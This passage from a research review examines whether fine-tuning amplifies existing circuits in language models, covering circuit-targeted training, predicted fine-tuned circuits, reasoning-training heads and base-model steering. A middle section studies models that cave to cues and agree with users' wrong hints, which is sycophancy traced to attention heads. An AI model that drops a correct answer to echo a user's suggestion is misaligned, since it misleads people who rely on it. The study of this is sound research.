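If fine-tuning mainly strengthens existing circuits, researchers should be able to find the relevant components in advance and train only those. Nikhil Prakash, who led the box-tracking study, and three colleagues based a method on this idea in *Constructive Circuit Amplification*. They applied it to four instruction-tuned models of 2 to 13 billion parameters, using school-level word problems.

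The method first has the model write a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem. The researchers add the tokens of one solution step by step, let the model finish each time, and find the first token that changes the final answer from right to wrong or the reverse. They then learn a mask that selects the parts of attention heads and the MLP neurons that most favour the better token at that point when their output is doubled. They train only the selected parts, for up to 50 steps.

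| Model | Before training | Selected parts only | Any part | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.7% | 88.1% | 87.5% | 85.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 41.1% | 52.5% | 53.2% | 57.9% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 74.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% | 79.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.9% | 79.4% | 80.6% | 74.6% |

The selected components made up between 0.17% and 1.59% of the total. Training only these components gave nearly the same accuracy as letting the same procedure change any part of the model. A small set of components was enough for most of the improvement this procedure could produce, as the amplification claim predicts.

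The researchers did not test an equally small set of randomly chosen parts, so we can't tell whether the selected ones were special. The method also trains only on problems that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails, which excludes the problems it always fails, the ones most likely to require something new. Gemma 2 2B had the lowest starting accuracy and lost 39% of its problems this way, compared with 20% to 24% for the other three models. Ordinary LoRA, which trained on all the problems, also had its largest advantage on Gemma 2 2B. This result is consistent with amplification being less likely to be enough when base accuracy is low, though one model can't establish a pattern.

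Chen and colleagues ran the missing random comparison, but with a different method and different tasks. They used circuit discovery to select 800 components in Mistral-7B before training, then trained only those. For comparison, they trained 800 random components with the same split between attention and MLPs. On arithmetic, training either set worked better than training the whole model, but the selected components did no better than the random ones. When they varied the number of components from 500 to 4,000, arithmetic accuracy stayed between 71% and 76% with the selected components and between 72% and 75% with the random ones.

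Chen and colleagues suggest that training fewer components made the task easier to optimise, whichever components they were. The located components did have a small advantage when the model was trained to forget biological facts. The model answered 73.6% of questions about those facts wrongly with the located components and 71.6% with the random ones. The researchers attribute this to factual knowledge being mainly in MLPs, whose circuits move less during training.

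This counts against the idea that the base circuit identifies the right place to train, but it is not strong evidence against amplification. By the paper's figures, 800 components are about a fifth of the total, so a random selection would include some of the circuit. Training components outside the circuit could also strengthen it by sending it clearer inputs. The arithmetic results also need some caution, because the researchers write that accuracy never rose above its level before training but elsewhere report that it started below 40% and rose by 32.6 points.

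When Chen and colleagues selected components from the circuit of an already fine-tuned model, arithmetic accuracy improved substantially. CircuitLoRA also uses the fine-tuned circuit, which it compares with the circuit from before fine-tuning. In both studies, using the fine-tuned circuit to choose where to train worked better than choosing at random. Some important components must therefore have ranked too low in the base model for circuit discovery to select them. They could have been weak parts of the old mechanism or parts of a new one.

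### Predicting the fine-tuned circuit

Using the fine-tuned circuit to guide training has an obvious drawback, because someone has to fine-tune the model first. Three of the same researchers tried to predict that circuit from the base model in *Beyond Static Interpretability*. They train the model briefly on 1% of the data at 1% of the normal learning rate, which gives a small change in the weights, $\Delta\theta$. They then estimate how each component's effect on the answer would change if the weights moved $K$ times as far in the same direction:

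$$E_{\text{tuned}} \approx E_{\text{base}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[S(\theta) + S(\theta + K\Delta\theta)\right] \cdot K\Delta\theta.$$

Here $E$ is the component's effect, $\theta$ is the base model's weights, and $S$ is how quickly the effect changes as the weights change. The formula averages the rates of change at the start and at the predicted end, then multiplies that average by the distance between them. The researchers repeat the estimate for ten values of $K$ and average the results.

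The researchers tested the prediction by using it to decide what to train in Mistral-7B. In one version, they trained only the highest-ranked 20% of individual weights. In the other, they used LoRA and gave more trainable weights to the higher-ranked components.

| How the researchers chose what to train | Arithmetic, 20% of weights | Arithmetic, LoRA | Boolean logic, 20% of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
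| No selection | 15.7% | 71.8% | 69.3% |
| Random | 43.8% | 76.4% | 88.3% |
| Base circuit | 55.8% | 83.5% | 87.5% |
| Circuit after the brief training | 87.2% | 99.6% | 92.8% |
| Predicted circuit | 98.8% | 100.0% | 98.5% |

The predicted circuit was the best guide in every column. Unlike in the previous study, the base circuit also beat a random choice on arithmetic, by 12 points in one version and 7 in the other. It was no better than a random choice on Boolean logic. How useful the base circuit is therefore seems to depend on the task and the training set-up.

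Training all the weights gave only 15.7% accuracy on arithmetic, close to the 14.3% expected from guessing among seven options. That run evidently failed to learn the task, so the other methods' large advantage over it means little, and the comparison with random selection is more informative.

The researchers also compared the base and predicted circuits with the circuit of a fully fine-tuned model on four tasks, including name-matching. The base circuit shared only 18% to 24% of its 50 most important components with the fine-tuned one, while the predicted circuit shared 28% to 36%. The base circuit's overlap is well above chance among more than 2,000 components, but much lower than the overlaps in earlier studies of name-matching.

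A list of the 50 top-ranked components can change a great deal when components near the cut-off change rank, and the paper does not report how much two measurements of the same model would differ. Low overlap is therefore not enough to infer a new mechanism. The researchers nevertheless argue that the base model lacks the richer mechanisms in their predicted circuit because it has not fully learned the task. Their example is name-matching, which they elsewhere group with the tasks that have higher accuracy before fine-tuning.

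They also relate the amount of change to base accuracy. For tasks on which the model started with higher accuracy, the prediction worked best when $K$ was between 0 and 10. For arithmetic and Boolean logic, where starting accuracy was near zero, it worked well for values from 10 to 80. The researchers conclude that a model with a less complete mechanism has to change further. But both tasks give the model a list of possible answers, and guessing from the list would have scored about 14% on arithmetic and 50% on Boolean logic. Scores near zero suggest that the base model usually wasn't choosing from the list, so some of the extra change may have come from learning to answer from it.

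## Cue-following traced through post-training in models up to 70B parameters

Most of the studies of arithmetic and letter counting examined the researchers' own fine-tuning on one narrow task. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta and colleagues instead studied the post-training of publicly released models, following a circuit that underlies their habit of giving up a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one. They found that the responsible attention heads already existed after pretraining, and that post-training changed when and how strongly the models used them. This is good evidence from real post-training that fine-tuning amplifies existing circuits, but it concerns a bad habit rather than a new skill, and the circuit tests stop at 14 billion parameters.

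### The cue task

Each test item is a multiple-choice question in two versions, one of which adds a cue, meaning text that points to a wrong option without giving real evidence for it. The main experiments use four kinds:

- a suggested answer, such as "I think the answer is B"
- a fake earlier answer that the prompt attributes to the model
- an irrelevant fact about the wrong option
- an earlier example that shows the same question with a wrong label

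A model caves if it answers correctly without the cue and picks the cued option with it. Caving rates in the post-trained models ranged from 4% to 98%, depending on the model and the cue. Caving counts only complete switches, so the researchers also measured susceptibility, which is how far the cue raises the probability of the wrong option $X$:

$$\Delta p_X = p(X \mid \text{cue}) - p(X \mid \text{no cue}).$$

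If a cue raises that probability from 0.10 to 0.30, susceptibility is 0.20, even if the model still answers correctly.

The models come from six families and have between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters. Two families, Tulu-3 and OLMo-2, have public checkpoints from each stage of post-training. The last stage for both is reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answers.

### A few heads for four kinds of cue

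Gupta and colleagues used activation patching to find the circuit. At the last token of the prompt, they replaced each head's output with its output on the version without a cue. They ranked heads by how many correct answers each one restored alone, then patched the top eight together, almost entirely on examples they had not used for the ranking.

The eight heads reversed 92% of the switched answers in Llama-3.1-8B, 85% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 69% in Gemma-2-9B. Random sets of eight reversed at most 8%. When the researchers left one kind of cue out of the ranking in two models, the chosen heads still reversed 60% to 98% of the switches that cue caused. The four biases therefore share most of a circuit. In Qwen-2.5-14B, the largest model with a circuit test, eight heads reversed only 44% and sixteen reversed 58%. The circuit was more spread out than in Qwen-2.5-7B, though one pair of models can't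 establish a trend.

Some of these heads, which the researchers call readers, attend most strongly to the letter of the cued option. Patching others, called writers, restores many answers, but writers usually attend to something else. There is little evidence that readers pick up the letter and writers pass it on to the answer, though that is the natural interpretation. The letter also appears in the list of options, so a head may attend to it because the model is already about to choose that option.

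Gupta and colleagues tested the route only in Gemma-2-2b. Patching three readers reversed 17 of 76 switches, but only 1 when they held the writers' outputs fixed. Patching three random heads from the same layers reversed 10 switches, and 3 with the writers' outputs fixed. The writers evidently pass on signals from many heads, not only the readers.

### What the base models already had

Base models also cave to cues, but the prompt format can hide this. The table gives caving rates for four of the six base and post-trained model pairs, on questions that both models in a pair answered correctly without a cue.

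| Model | Base, plain text | Post-trained, plain text | Base, chat format | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 58% | 0% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 71% | 25% | 2% | 37% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 51% | 19% | 46% | 15% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33% | 43% | 19% | 77% |

In chat format, post-training seems to create caving in Llama and Gemma. In plain text, which both the base and post-trained versions can process, it reduces caving in the same models. In OLMo-2, post-training increased caving in plain text, but the increase was not statistically significant when the researchers scored generated answers instead of letter probabilities.

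If post-training had built cue-following into the circuit's heads, restoring their old weights should reduce it. Gupta and colleagues copied the base model's query and output weights for three readers and three writers into the fine-tuned Tulu-3-8B. Caving was 80% before the copy and 81% to 82% after it. As a check on the method, they copied the fine-tuned model's first 12 layers into the base model, and its caving in chat format rose from 21% to 90%. Its accuracy without a cue also rose, from 3% to 72%, so those layers seem to help the model handle the chat format more generally. Post-training may still have changed the inputs to the six heads, because the layers around them kept their tuned weights in the first test.

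Training the Llama-3.1-8B base model on about 200 generic assistant examples got it to answer in chat format and also made it cave to cues in that format, although none of the examples contained a cue. After 50 training steps, caving reached 86% to 94%, compared with 80% for the developers' model, which had trained on 939,000 examples. The eight heads found in Meta's post-trained Llama reversed 54% to 73% of the new switches, while random sets of heads reversed at most 3%. Even training on 200 examples of computer code raised caving to between 81% and 91%.

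The most direct evidence of a pretrained circuit comes from prompting the base model without training it. Putting eight ordinary user-assistant exchanges before the question raised the base model's rate of caving from 22% to 69% on one set of items. On a larger set, patching the three reader heads and three writer heads reversed 53% of the switches that the exchanges had caused, compared with an average of 2% for random heads. The base model's weights never changed, so pretraining must have produced these heads' ability to carry a cue.

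The chat layout also affected how often the base model caved. On 41 items that it got right in either layout, it caved on 46% when the exchanges had user and assistant roles and on none when the same text had no roles. Those items came from only 11 questions, and the researchers had not planned the comparison.

### From preference optimisation to reinforcement learning

Gupta and colleagues next compared each DPO checkpoint with the final checkpoint that reinforcement learning produced from it. Across five models and up to four sets of items, susceptibility rose in 12 of 13 comparisons, and 11 of the increases were significant after correction for multiple tests. The increases were modest, between 0.009 and 0.116. Since reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers, stronger cue-following was presumably a side effect.

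The choice of training recipe had a larger effect than this last stage. Meta's post-trained model starts from the same 8B base as Tulu-3, but its susceptibility is 0.15 to 0.16 lower than that of the final Tulu-3 checkpoint. On the same kinds of item, that gap is two to three times the increase from Tulu-3's reinforcement learning.

Preference data are one possible source of such differences. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, used the OLMo 3 post-training pipeline to train models on pairs of answers written by two teacher models. Although the data were neutral, the trained model's tendency to agree with users closely followed the ratio between the teachers' tendencies. This held for DPO and six other training objectives. The result explains how a recipe can make a model more agreeable, and is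 compatible with the recipe acting through heads the base model already had.

### Swapping attention between stages

To find what reinforcement learning had changed, Gupta and colleagues swapped attention patterns between checkpoints. An attention pattern is the set of weights that determines how much each token position reads from the earlier ones. They ran the DPO and final checkpoints on the same prompt, then made one use the other's patterns in the six layers just below the lowest reader. Everything else in the model stayed the same. They measured the effect as

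$$M = \frac{S_{\text{swapped}} - S_{\text{own}}}{S_{\text{donor}} - S_{\text{own}}},$$

where $S_{\text{own}}$ is the normal susceptibility of the checkpoint that receives the patterns, $S_{\text{swapped}}$ is its susceptibility after the swap, and $S_{\text{donor}}$ is that of the checkpoint that supplies them. As an invented example, suppose the two checkpoints have susceptibilities of 0.30 and 0.36. If the swap raises the lower one to 0.34, then $M$ is 0.04/0.06, or about 67%.

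For suggested answers, $M$ was 72% to 73% in Tulu-3-8B and 61% to 62% in OLMo-2-7B, whichever checkpoint received the patterns. On two held-out kinds of cue, the swap moved 48% to 78% of the difference in the three cases with a measurable difference.

The researchers required the six chosen layers to move more than twice as much as any control set outside the middle and reader layers. This control failed in Tulu-3, where two random sets moved 63% to 74%, about as much as the chosen layers. Both sets contained the layer with the main writer head. The researchers then drew 20 new random sets for each model, excluding that layer too, and none moved as much as 30%. The new controls are good evidence that the change is local to the circuit and the layers that feed it, but the researchers had found the explanation for the failed control on the same questions, which number only 57 for Tulu-3 and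 54 for OLMo-2.

The swap suggests a kind of amplification that comparing heads could miss. When the researchers scaled the reader heads' own attention to the cue in Tulu-3, susceptibility did not move towards that of the other checkpoint. Scaling attention in the six layers below those heads moved it nearly all the way. Reinforcement learning seems to have changed the information that reaches the circuit more than it changed what the reader heads do.

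Those lower layers already influenced cue-following before post-training. In the Llama base model, raising their attention to the cue in steps from zero to four times its normal level increased susceptibility at every step, from 0.05 to 0.23. In the OLMo base model, susceptibility rose from 0.02 to 0.34, then fell to 0.32 at the highest setting. The overall pattern is similar, but the OLMo result did not meet the researchers' criterion that susceptibility rise at every step.

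*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* also reports an important early step, in which a stated opinion enters the residual stream at the last prompt token before the model retrieves its answer. Disabling a few early heads greatly reduces agreement but leaves factual accuracy mostly intact.

### How far the cue results reach

Gupta and colleagues list 13 rules they set in advance that their results did not meet. They recorded the rules in a project log without external timestamps. Only four of the 13 comparisons between DPO and reinforcement learning had decision rules before data collection. The researchers built the set of weaker cues, which supplies most of the evidence on size, after finding that both checkpoints gave in to stronger cues almost every time. These failures weaken the detailed account of readers, writers and layers more than the finding that the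 main heads were present in the base model.

The circuit matters much less outside multiple choice. On open questions where the user states a wrong belief, patching the circuit reversed 15.6% of the switches in Gemma-2-2b and 7.1% in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 7.1% and 5.4% for the best random sets. A model's tendency to agree with users in long conversations could therefore depend largely on other components.

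Caving is also an easy case for the amplification claim. Copying a letter from the prompt is a basic ability, and the base models already misused it this way. The experiments show that post-training can adjust such a habit through an inherited circuit, but they include no task that the base models could not do.

### Model size and amount of training

The 70B result seems to suggest that reinforcement learning stops affecting cue-following in large models. The table shows how susceptibility to the weaker cues changes from the DPO checkpoint to the final one.

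| Model | Parameters | Items | Change in susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 | 7B | 212 | +0.074 |
| Tulu-3 | 8B | 232 | +0.075 |
| OLMo-2 | 13B | 244 | +0.015 |
| OLMo-2 | 32B | 305 | +0.031 |
| Tulu-3 | 70B | 123 | −0.001 |

But the reinforcement-learning stage barely changed the 70B model. Its weights moved by 0.0016% relative to their size, while the 8B model's moved by about 0.07%, 45 times as much. The two Tulu-3 models therefore differ both in size and in how much this stage changed them, and either difference could explain why only one became more susceptible. The OLMo-2 models also show no steady trend with size, since the 32B model changed more than the 13B one.

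Update size is an imperfect measure of training. A long run can leave the weights close to where they started, and a small change to the right weights can have a large effect. Even so, Gupta and colleagues accept that the null result is weak evidence about reinforcement learning at 70B, and they measured only behaviour in the 32B and 70B models.

The fine-tuning experiment with 200 examples varied the amount of training while keeping the base model fixed. The developers' Tulu-3 model, trained on about 4,700 times as many examples, caved no more often. For this habit, a little supervised fine-tuning produces most of the effect and further data add almost nothing, as one would expect if training switches on an existing circuit. The same pattern can't be assumed for skills that take long training to learn. For those, the informative case would be a large model after a long training run, such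 as a closed frontier model trained to reason with reinforcement learning.

### A security-tuned Llama

Cue-following is a side effect of post-training. In *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics*, Fetterman (2026) studied how a model decides whether a PowerShell script is malicious, a task closer to what the developers wanted. PowerShell is a scripting language for managing computers, and harmless and harmful scripts often use the same suspicious commands. The model, Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, is the Llama-3.1-8B base model after further pretraining on security text and then instruction tuning.

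Fetterman compared pairs of harmless and malicious scripts that shared a suspicious command. Patching four attention heads in Layer 12 removed about 81% of the model's average preference for the verdict "malicious" and reversed the verdict in 87 of 293 pairs. The route was similar in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's general-purpose model, where traced pairs most often began with the same first-layer head and Layer 12 again had the strongest effect.

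However, the strongest head in Layer 12 was head 15 in the security model and head 28 in Llama, where the effect was also spread over more heads. Patching comparable routes lowered the malicious score by 3.82 in the security model and 5.45 in Llama, so security training had not simply made the old heads stronger. Fetterman concludes that training concentrated an inherited route and added associations between particular commands and the verdict. The paper attributes those associations to the MLP layers before Layer 13 but does not trace how they work, so those layers could contain a new computation.

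Both models come from the Llama base, one through Meta's instruction tuning and the other through the security training. The route they share probably came from that base model, which Fetterman did not test. Some of the differences between them could therefore come from Meta's tuning.

Both models were also already good at the task. On a smaller set of 74 pairs, Llama classified 95.3% of scripts correctly and the security model classified all of them correctly. For the circuit tests, Fetterman started with 380 pairs and dropped those with a misclassified script, leaving 293. This makes the patching results easier to interpret, but it also removes the scripts on which security training was most likely to have taught something new.

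### Circuits across model size without fine-tuning

Pretraining research separates model size from amount of training more cleanly. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) used the Pythia models, which all trained on the same 300 billion tokens and have 154 public checkpoints each. They found circuits for four simple tasks, including name-matching, in models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and measured behaviour in models of up to 12 billion.

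Above a certain size, larger models did not learn these tasks any earlier. In most of the models, induction heads appeared soon after two billion tokens of training, and name movers appeared after two to eight billion.

The heads in a circuit kept changing after it had formed. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and stopped being one after 30 billion, while others took over. Yet the main steps of the name-matching method stayed the same throughout training and were similar in the larger models. Larger models tended to have circuits with more components, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.90 depending on the task. If pretraining can replace heads without changing the method, finding different heads after fine-tuning is weak evidence of a new mechanism.

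Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that even small models could learn, and they warn that harder tasks may allow more varied methods. They also studied only one model family, and a later comparison suggests that the choice of family matters. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) counted how many heads had to be disabled to remove 80% of performance in Pythia and Qwen2.5 models.

| Task | Pythia (160M, 1.4B, 6.9B) | Qwen2.5 (0.5B, 1.5B, 7B) |
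|---|---|---|
| Name-matching | 5, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | over 20, 22, 28 | 2, 6, 6 |
| Recalling facts that the whole family knew | 135, 50, 93 | 1, 1, 1 |

The two families differ more from each other than small and large models differ within each family. Venkatesh attributes this to grouped-query attention in Qwen2.5, in which several heads share keys and values. Disabling one shared set can affect several heads at once, so the counts are not quite comparable. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the critical head for both name-matching and factual recall was in the first layer, where damage might disrupt almost any task. The families also had different training data, and Venkatesh acknowledges that only matched models with and without shared keys could isolate the cause.

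*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied the circuit that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, uses to pick the letter of the right answer in multiple-choice questions. Of Chinchilla's roughly 5,200 heads and MLP blocks, 45 accounted for 80% of the direct positive effect on the right letter. Patching all 45 together recovered most of the model's performance.

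Understanding what those components computed was harder. Some heads attended to the letter of the correct answer and copied it, apparently using its position in the list of answers. When the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, a simplified version of these heads recovered only a third to a half of the effect. With standard methods, they could find the last part of a circuit in a 70B model but only partly explain how it worked.

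This circuit also seemed to require a large model. When it had to give the letter of the answer, Chinchilla's 7B version scored 26%, about the same as guessing, while the 70B version scored 68%. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that the cause was the rarity of multiple-choice questions in the training data rather than the difficulty of the task. Results from newer models support this explanation. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, the Llama-3.1-8B base model gave the right letter 48% of the time on about 100 questions, most with four options. The scores are only roughly comparable because the questions differ from Chinchilla's, but a model of about the same size as the one that failed now has the skill before any fine-tuning. A fine-tuning study at 7B might have found no circuit to amplify in 2023 but would find one today.

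## Reasoning training: attention heads and features before and after

The answer in cue-following, arithmetic and name-matching tasks is a single letter, number or name, but a reasoning model may write thousands of words before it answers, trying an approach, checking its steps and sometimes starting again. Developers train such models mainly with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, or with distillation, a form of SFT that teaches the model to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning.

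The amplification claim is fairly well supported for reinforcement learning on mathematics, where base models can produce much of the trained behaviour if something else controls when they use it. It is less well supported for distillation. However, most of the evidence comes from Qwen models, whose pretraining data probably contained some of the test questions.

### Counting new heads

In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) make the main case against amplification. They argue that reasoning training produces "novel, functionally specialized attention heads", which they say are negligible in the base model but critical after training. They contrast this with the box-tracking study.

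Their starting point was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, which had already had instruction tuning. They gave it SFT on worked solutions from OpenR1-Math-220k, a public set of mathematics problems. In separate runs they used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, on the same problems or on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each problem, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward $R_i$ with the rest of the group:

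$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely.

The researchers used EAP-IG every 100 training steps to find the model's circuit for problems from AIME, an American high-school math competition. The baseline model's circuit had 56 heads, and they called a head emergent if it was in the trained model's circuit but not in the baseline's. They also analysed a model that DeepSeek distilled from its much larger R1.

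| Training | Emergent heads | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation by DeepSeek | 32 | Mostly in early and middle layers |
| SFT on OpenR1-Math-220k | 34 | About half present by step 100, and most lasted to the end |
| GRPO on OpenR1-Math-220k | 19 | Came and went as the reward rose and fell |
| GRPO on GSM8K | 20 | Came and went |

About two thirds of the baseline's heads were still in the circuit after distillation. The circuit also gained 32 heads, so the Jaccard index for heads was roughly 0.42.

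Park and colleagues interpret the table as a difference between training methods, with SFT adding lasting heads and GRPO searching for a small, useful set. But their SFT runs used a learning rate of $4 \times 10^{-5}$, 40 times the rate in the main GRPO run, and Jain and colleagues found that the learning rate alone could determine whether fine-tuning preserved an old capability. Park and colleagues also ran GRPO at $2 \times 10^{-5}$, but their table of emergent heads has no count for that run.

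The contrast between SFT and GRPO is even less clear in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. SFT again added heads that accumulated over training, but GRPO also activated many heads after step 500, although its learning rate was a fifth of the one used for Qwen. The researchers suggest that Llama needed broader changes because it started out weaker at mathematics, though they present this only as a correlation. If they are right, the small number of new heads in Qwen reflects what Qwen could already do as much as how GRPO works.

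### What "emergent" measures

A head near the cut-off can enter a circuit without doing anything new, as edges can in the arithmetic study. Park and colleagues kept the 5,000 highest-scoring edges for each circuit and then dropped those scoring below 0.1. If the score of a head's strongest edge rises from 0.09 to 0.11 during training, the head counts as emergent, although the score has grown by less than a quarter.

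The researchers also calculated a continuous measure of change for each head, which might seem to avoid this problem:

$$E = \frac{I_{\text{after}} - I_{\text{before}}}{I_{\text{after}} + I_{\text{before}}}.$$

Here $I$ is the head's share of the total importance in the circuit, counting only edges that passed the cut-off. The full formula also adds a tiny constant to prevent division by zero. The head in the example has an $I_{\text{before}}$ of zero, so its $E$ is almost 1, the same as for a head that had no influence before training. Neither measure can therefore distinguish a strengthened head from a new one.

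The prompts also differ between models. To find the baseline's circuit, the researchers used the start of one of its own answers, such as "To solve this problem, we'll", as the clean text and the start of a reasoning model's answer as the corrupted text. For the reasoning models they swapped the two, so openings such as "Okay, so I have this problem" became the clean text. The scores therefore favour heads that respond to the difference between two styles of opening, and some of these heads may have little to do with solving the problem.

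Qwen3-8B can answer with or without written reasoning, depending on a marker in the prompt. Researchers compared the two modes and found no heads exclusive to the reasoning mode, but many that appeared only when reasoning was off. Both circuits come from the same weights, so changing the prompt was enough to make heads "emerge".

DeepSeek trained the distilled model from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, not from the baseline, which is the instruction-tuned version of that model. Some of the 32 emergent heads may therefore reflect how instruction tuning changed the baseline.

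### What happened when the heads were off

Park and colleagues tested the heads by setting the output of about five to ten of them to zero while the model solved problems. They did this in two distilled models, using heads from three sources. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on AIME 2024 and on AMC, an easier competition.

| Heads disabled | 1.5B, AIME | 1.5B, AMC | 7B, AIME | 7B, AMC |
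|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 66.2 | 40.0 | 81.9 |
| Emergent heads | 26.6 | 59.0 | 53.3 | 78.3 |
| Heads only in the baseline's circuit | 30.0 | 53.0 | 53.3 | 83.1 |
| Heads for trivia questions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 79.5 |

AIME has 30 problems, so the smaller model's drop from 30.0% to 26.6% is a single problem. Disabling heads that had supposedly left the circuit lowered that model's AMC score more than disabling the emergent heads did. In the 7B model, disabling the emergent heads raised the AIME score by four problems. Only disabling the trivia heads had a large effect, and only in the smaller model, where those heads probably do something that all text generation needs.

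Setting a head to zero is a crude test, because it also removes any constant signal that later layers rely on. In a pilot on AMC, the researchers instead replaced each head's output with its average. Disabling emergent heads this way reduced the score from about 60% to about 50%, and so did disabling baseline heads. They judged this method too weak to tell the groups apart, but the two groups may matter equally.

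Disabling the heads from the SFT run had a much larger effect, reducing scores on AIME, AMC and MATH-500 (a set of 500 competition-style problems) to almost nothing. However, the paper's scores for the intact model in this test (13.3% on AIME and 38.5% on AMC) match its scores for the baseline before SFT. If the researchers disabled the heads in the baseline, the baseline already depended on them, and SFT can't have created their function.

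Strengthening the GRPO heads in the baseline by 30% raised its MATH-500 score from 56.0% to 60.2%, and halving them instead raised it to 63.0%. Both changes cut the AIME score from 13.3% to 3.3%. If a head performed a reasoning step that training had amplified, strengthening and weakening it should have had opposite effects.

Having more heads didn't make the model better at mathematics either. After SFT, it newly failed more problems than it newly solved, often because it replaced a short calculation with a long, indirect one. GRPO did improve results for a time, with the MATH-500 score peaking at about 67% within 200 steps of training on GSM8K.

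The study is evidence that reasoning training redistributes importance among heads, in a pattern that depends on the method and the starting model. It doesn't identify what any emergent head computes, so it can't establish a new mechanism. The paper describes GRPO as mostly re-optimising existing pathways, which is close to the amplification claim.

### An old direction with a new effect

Backtracking, in which a model stops, writes something like "Wait", and tries another approach, is one of the most visible behaviors of reasoning models. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for its origin in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek distilled from R1 using Llama-3.1-8B as the base model.

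They had GPT-4o mark each backtracking event in 300 solutions written by the reasoning model. They then ran both models over the same text and recorded the residual stream at layer 10, 8 to 13 tokens before each event. For each model, they subtracted the average activity over the whole set from the average at these positions. The result is a steering vector, a direction that researchers can add to a model's activity to change its behavior.

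The direction from the base model made the reasoning model backtrack about as often as the reasoning model's own direction did. The two directions were similar (cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated), but neither made the base model backtrack.

Ward and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning repurposed a representation the base model already had. This falls between amplification and a new mechanism, because the direction exists before training but its link to backtracking appears only afterward. The link could be a new computation, or it could already exist in the base model but be too weak for steering to reveal.

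It is also unclear what the direction represents. The researchers recorded it as they ran the base model on the reasoning model's text, so it may encode something general, such as doubt about the previous step. In the reasoning model, the direction was active through much of the text, whether or not the model was about to backtrack. Adding random noise also made the model write "Wait" more often, though the direction had a clearly larger effect. The researchers describe their result as an existence proof from one model and expect several such directions to work together.

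### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, asked how much of a reasoning model's advantage they could reproduce without changing the base model's weights. They studied nine pairs of base and reasoning models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Four of the reasoning models were trained with reinforcement learning, four with distillation, and one, QwQ-32B, with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

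The researchers first sorted the sentences in each reasoning model's solutions into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result. They found these categories without human labels by using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes a model's activity as a combination of a few recurring patterns. For each category, they then trained a steering vector that pushed the base model towards what the reasoning model would write.

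The two models then solved problems together. Where both preferred the same next token, the hybrid wrote it. Where they disagreed, the autoencoder read the category from the reasoning model's activity, and the researchers added the matching vector to the base model, which chose the token. A small trained network set the strength of the push. The share of the gap recovered is

$$\frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning} - \text{base}},$$

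where each term is an accuracy. The table gives the results on MATH-500.

| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 0.5B | RL | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 95% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | RL | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | RL | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | RL | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
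| R1-Distill 1.5B | Distillation | 66.5% | 68.1% | 93.4% | 6% |
| R1-Distill 8B | Distillation | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | 1% |
| R1-Distill 14B | Distillation | 63.4% | 69.5% | 97.0% | 18% |
| R1-Distill 32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | SFT, then RL | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Across MATH-500 and two other sets of mathematics problems, the hybrids recovered an average of 76% of the gap for the RL models. The paper gives 11% for the SFT models, a group that evidently includes QwQ-32B. The four distilled models alone average about 8.5%.

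The three 32B models make the fairest comparison because they share the base model Qwen2.5-32B and have gaps of similar size. The hybrid closed 20.7 points of the 34.7-point gap for the RL model, but only 5.4 of 36.5 for the distilled one. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it can already perform, while distillation also changes the steps.

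The case for reuse under reinforcement learning is good because the intervention was small. The hybrids for the RL models steered only about 5% to 12% of tokens with a handful of vectors, far too little to supply the solutions. Replacing the vectors with random ones made the hybrids perform worse than the base model.

But the base model relied on the reasoning model, which ran alongside it throughout to identify each point where the two would diverge. The vectors were also optimised to match the reasoning model's outputs. In control tests on the 1.5B and 32B RL models, the hybrids recovered about 77% of the gap with the right category and 20% to 28% with a random one. Up to a third of the effect may come from perturbing the base model at a suitable point, regardless of category.

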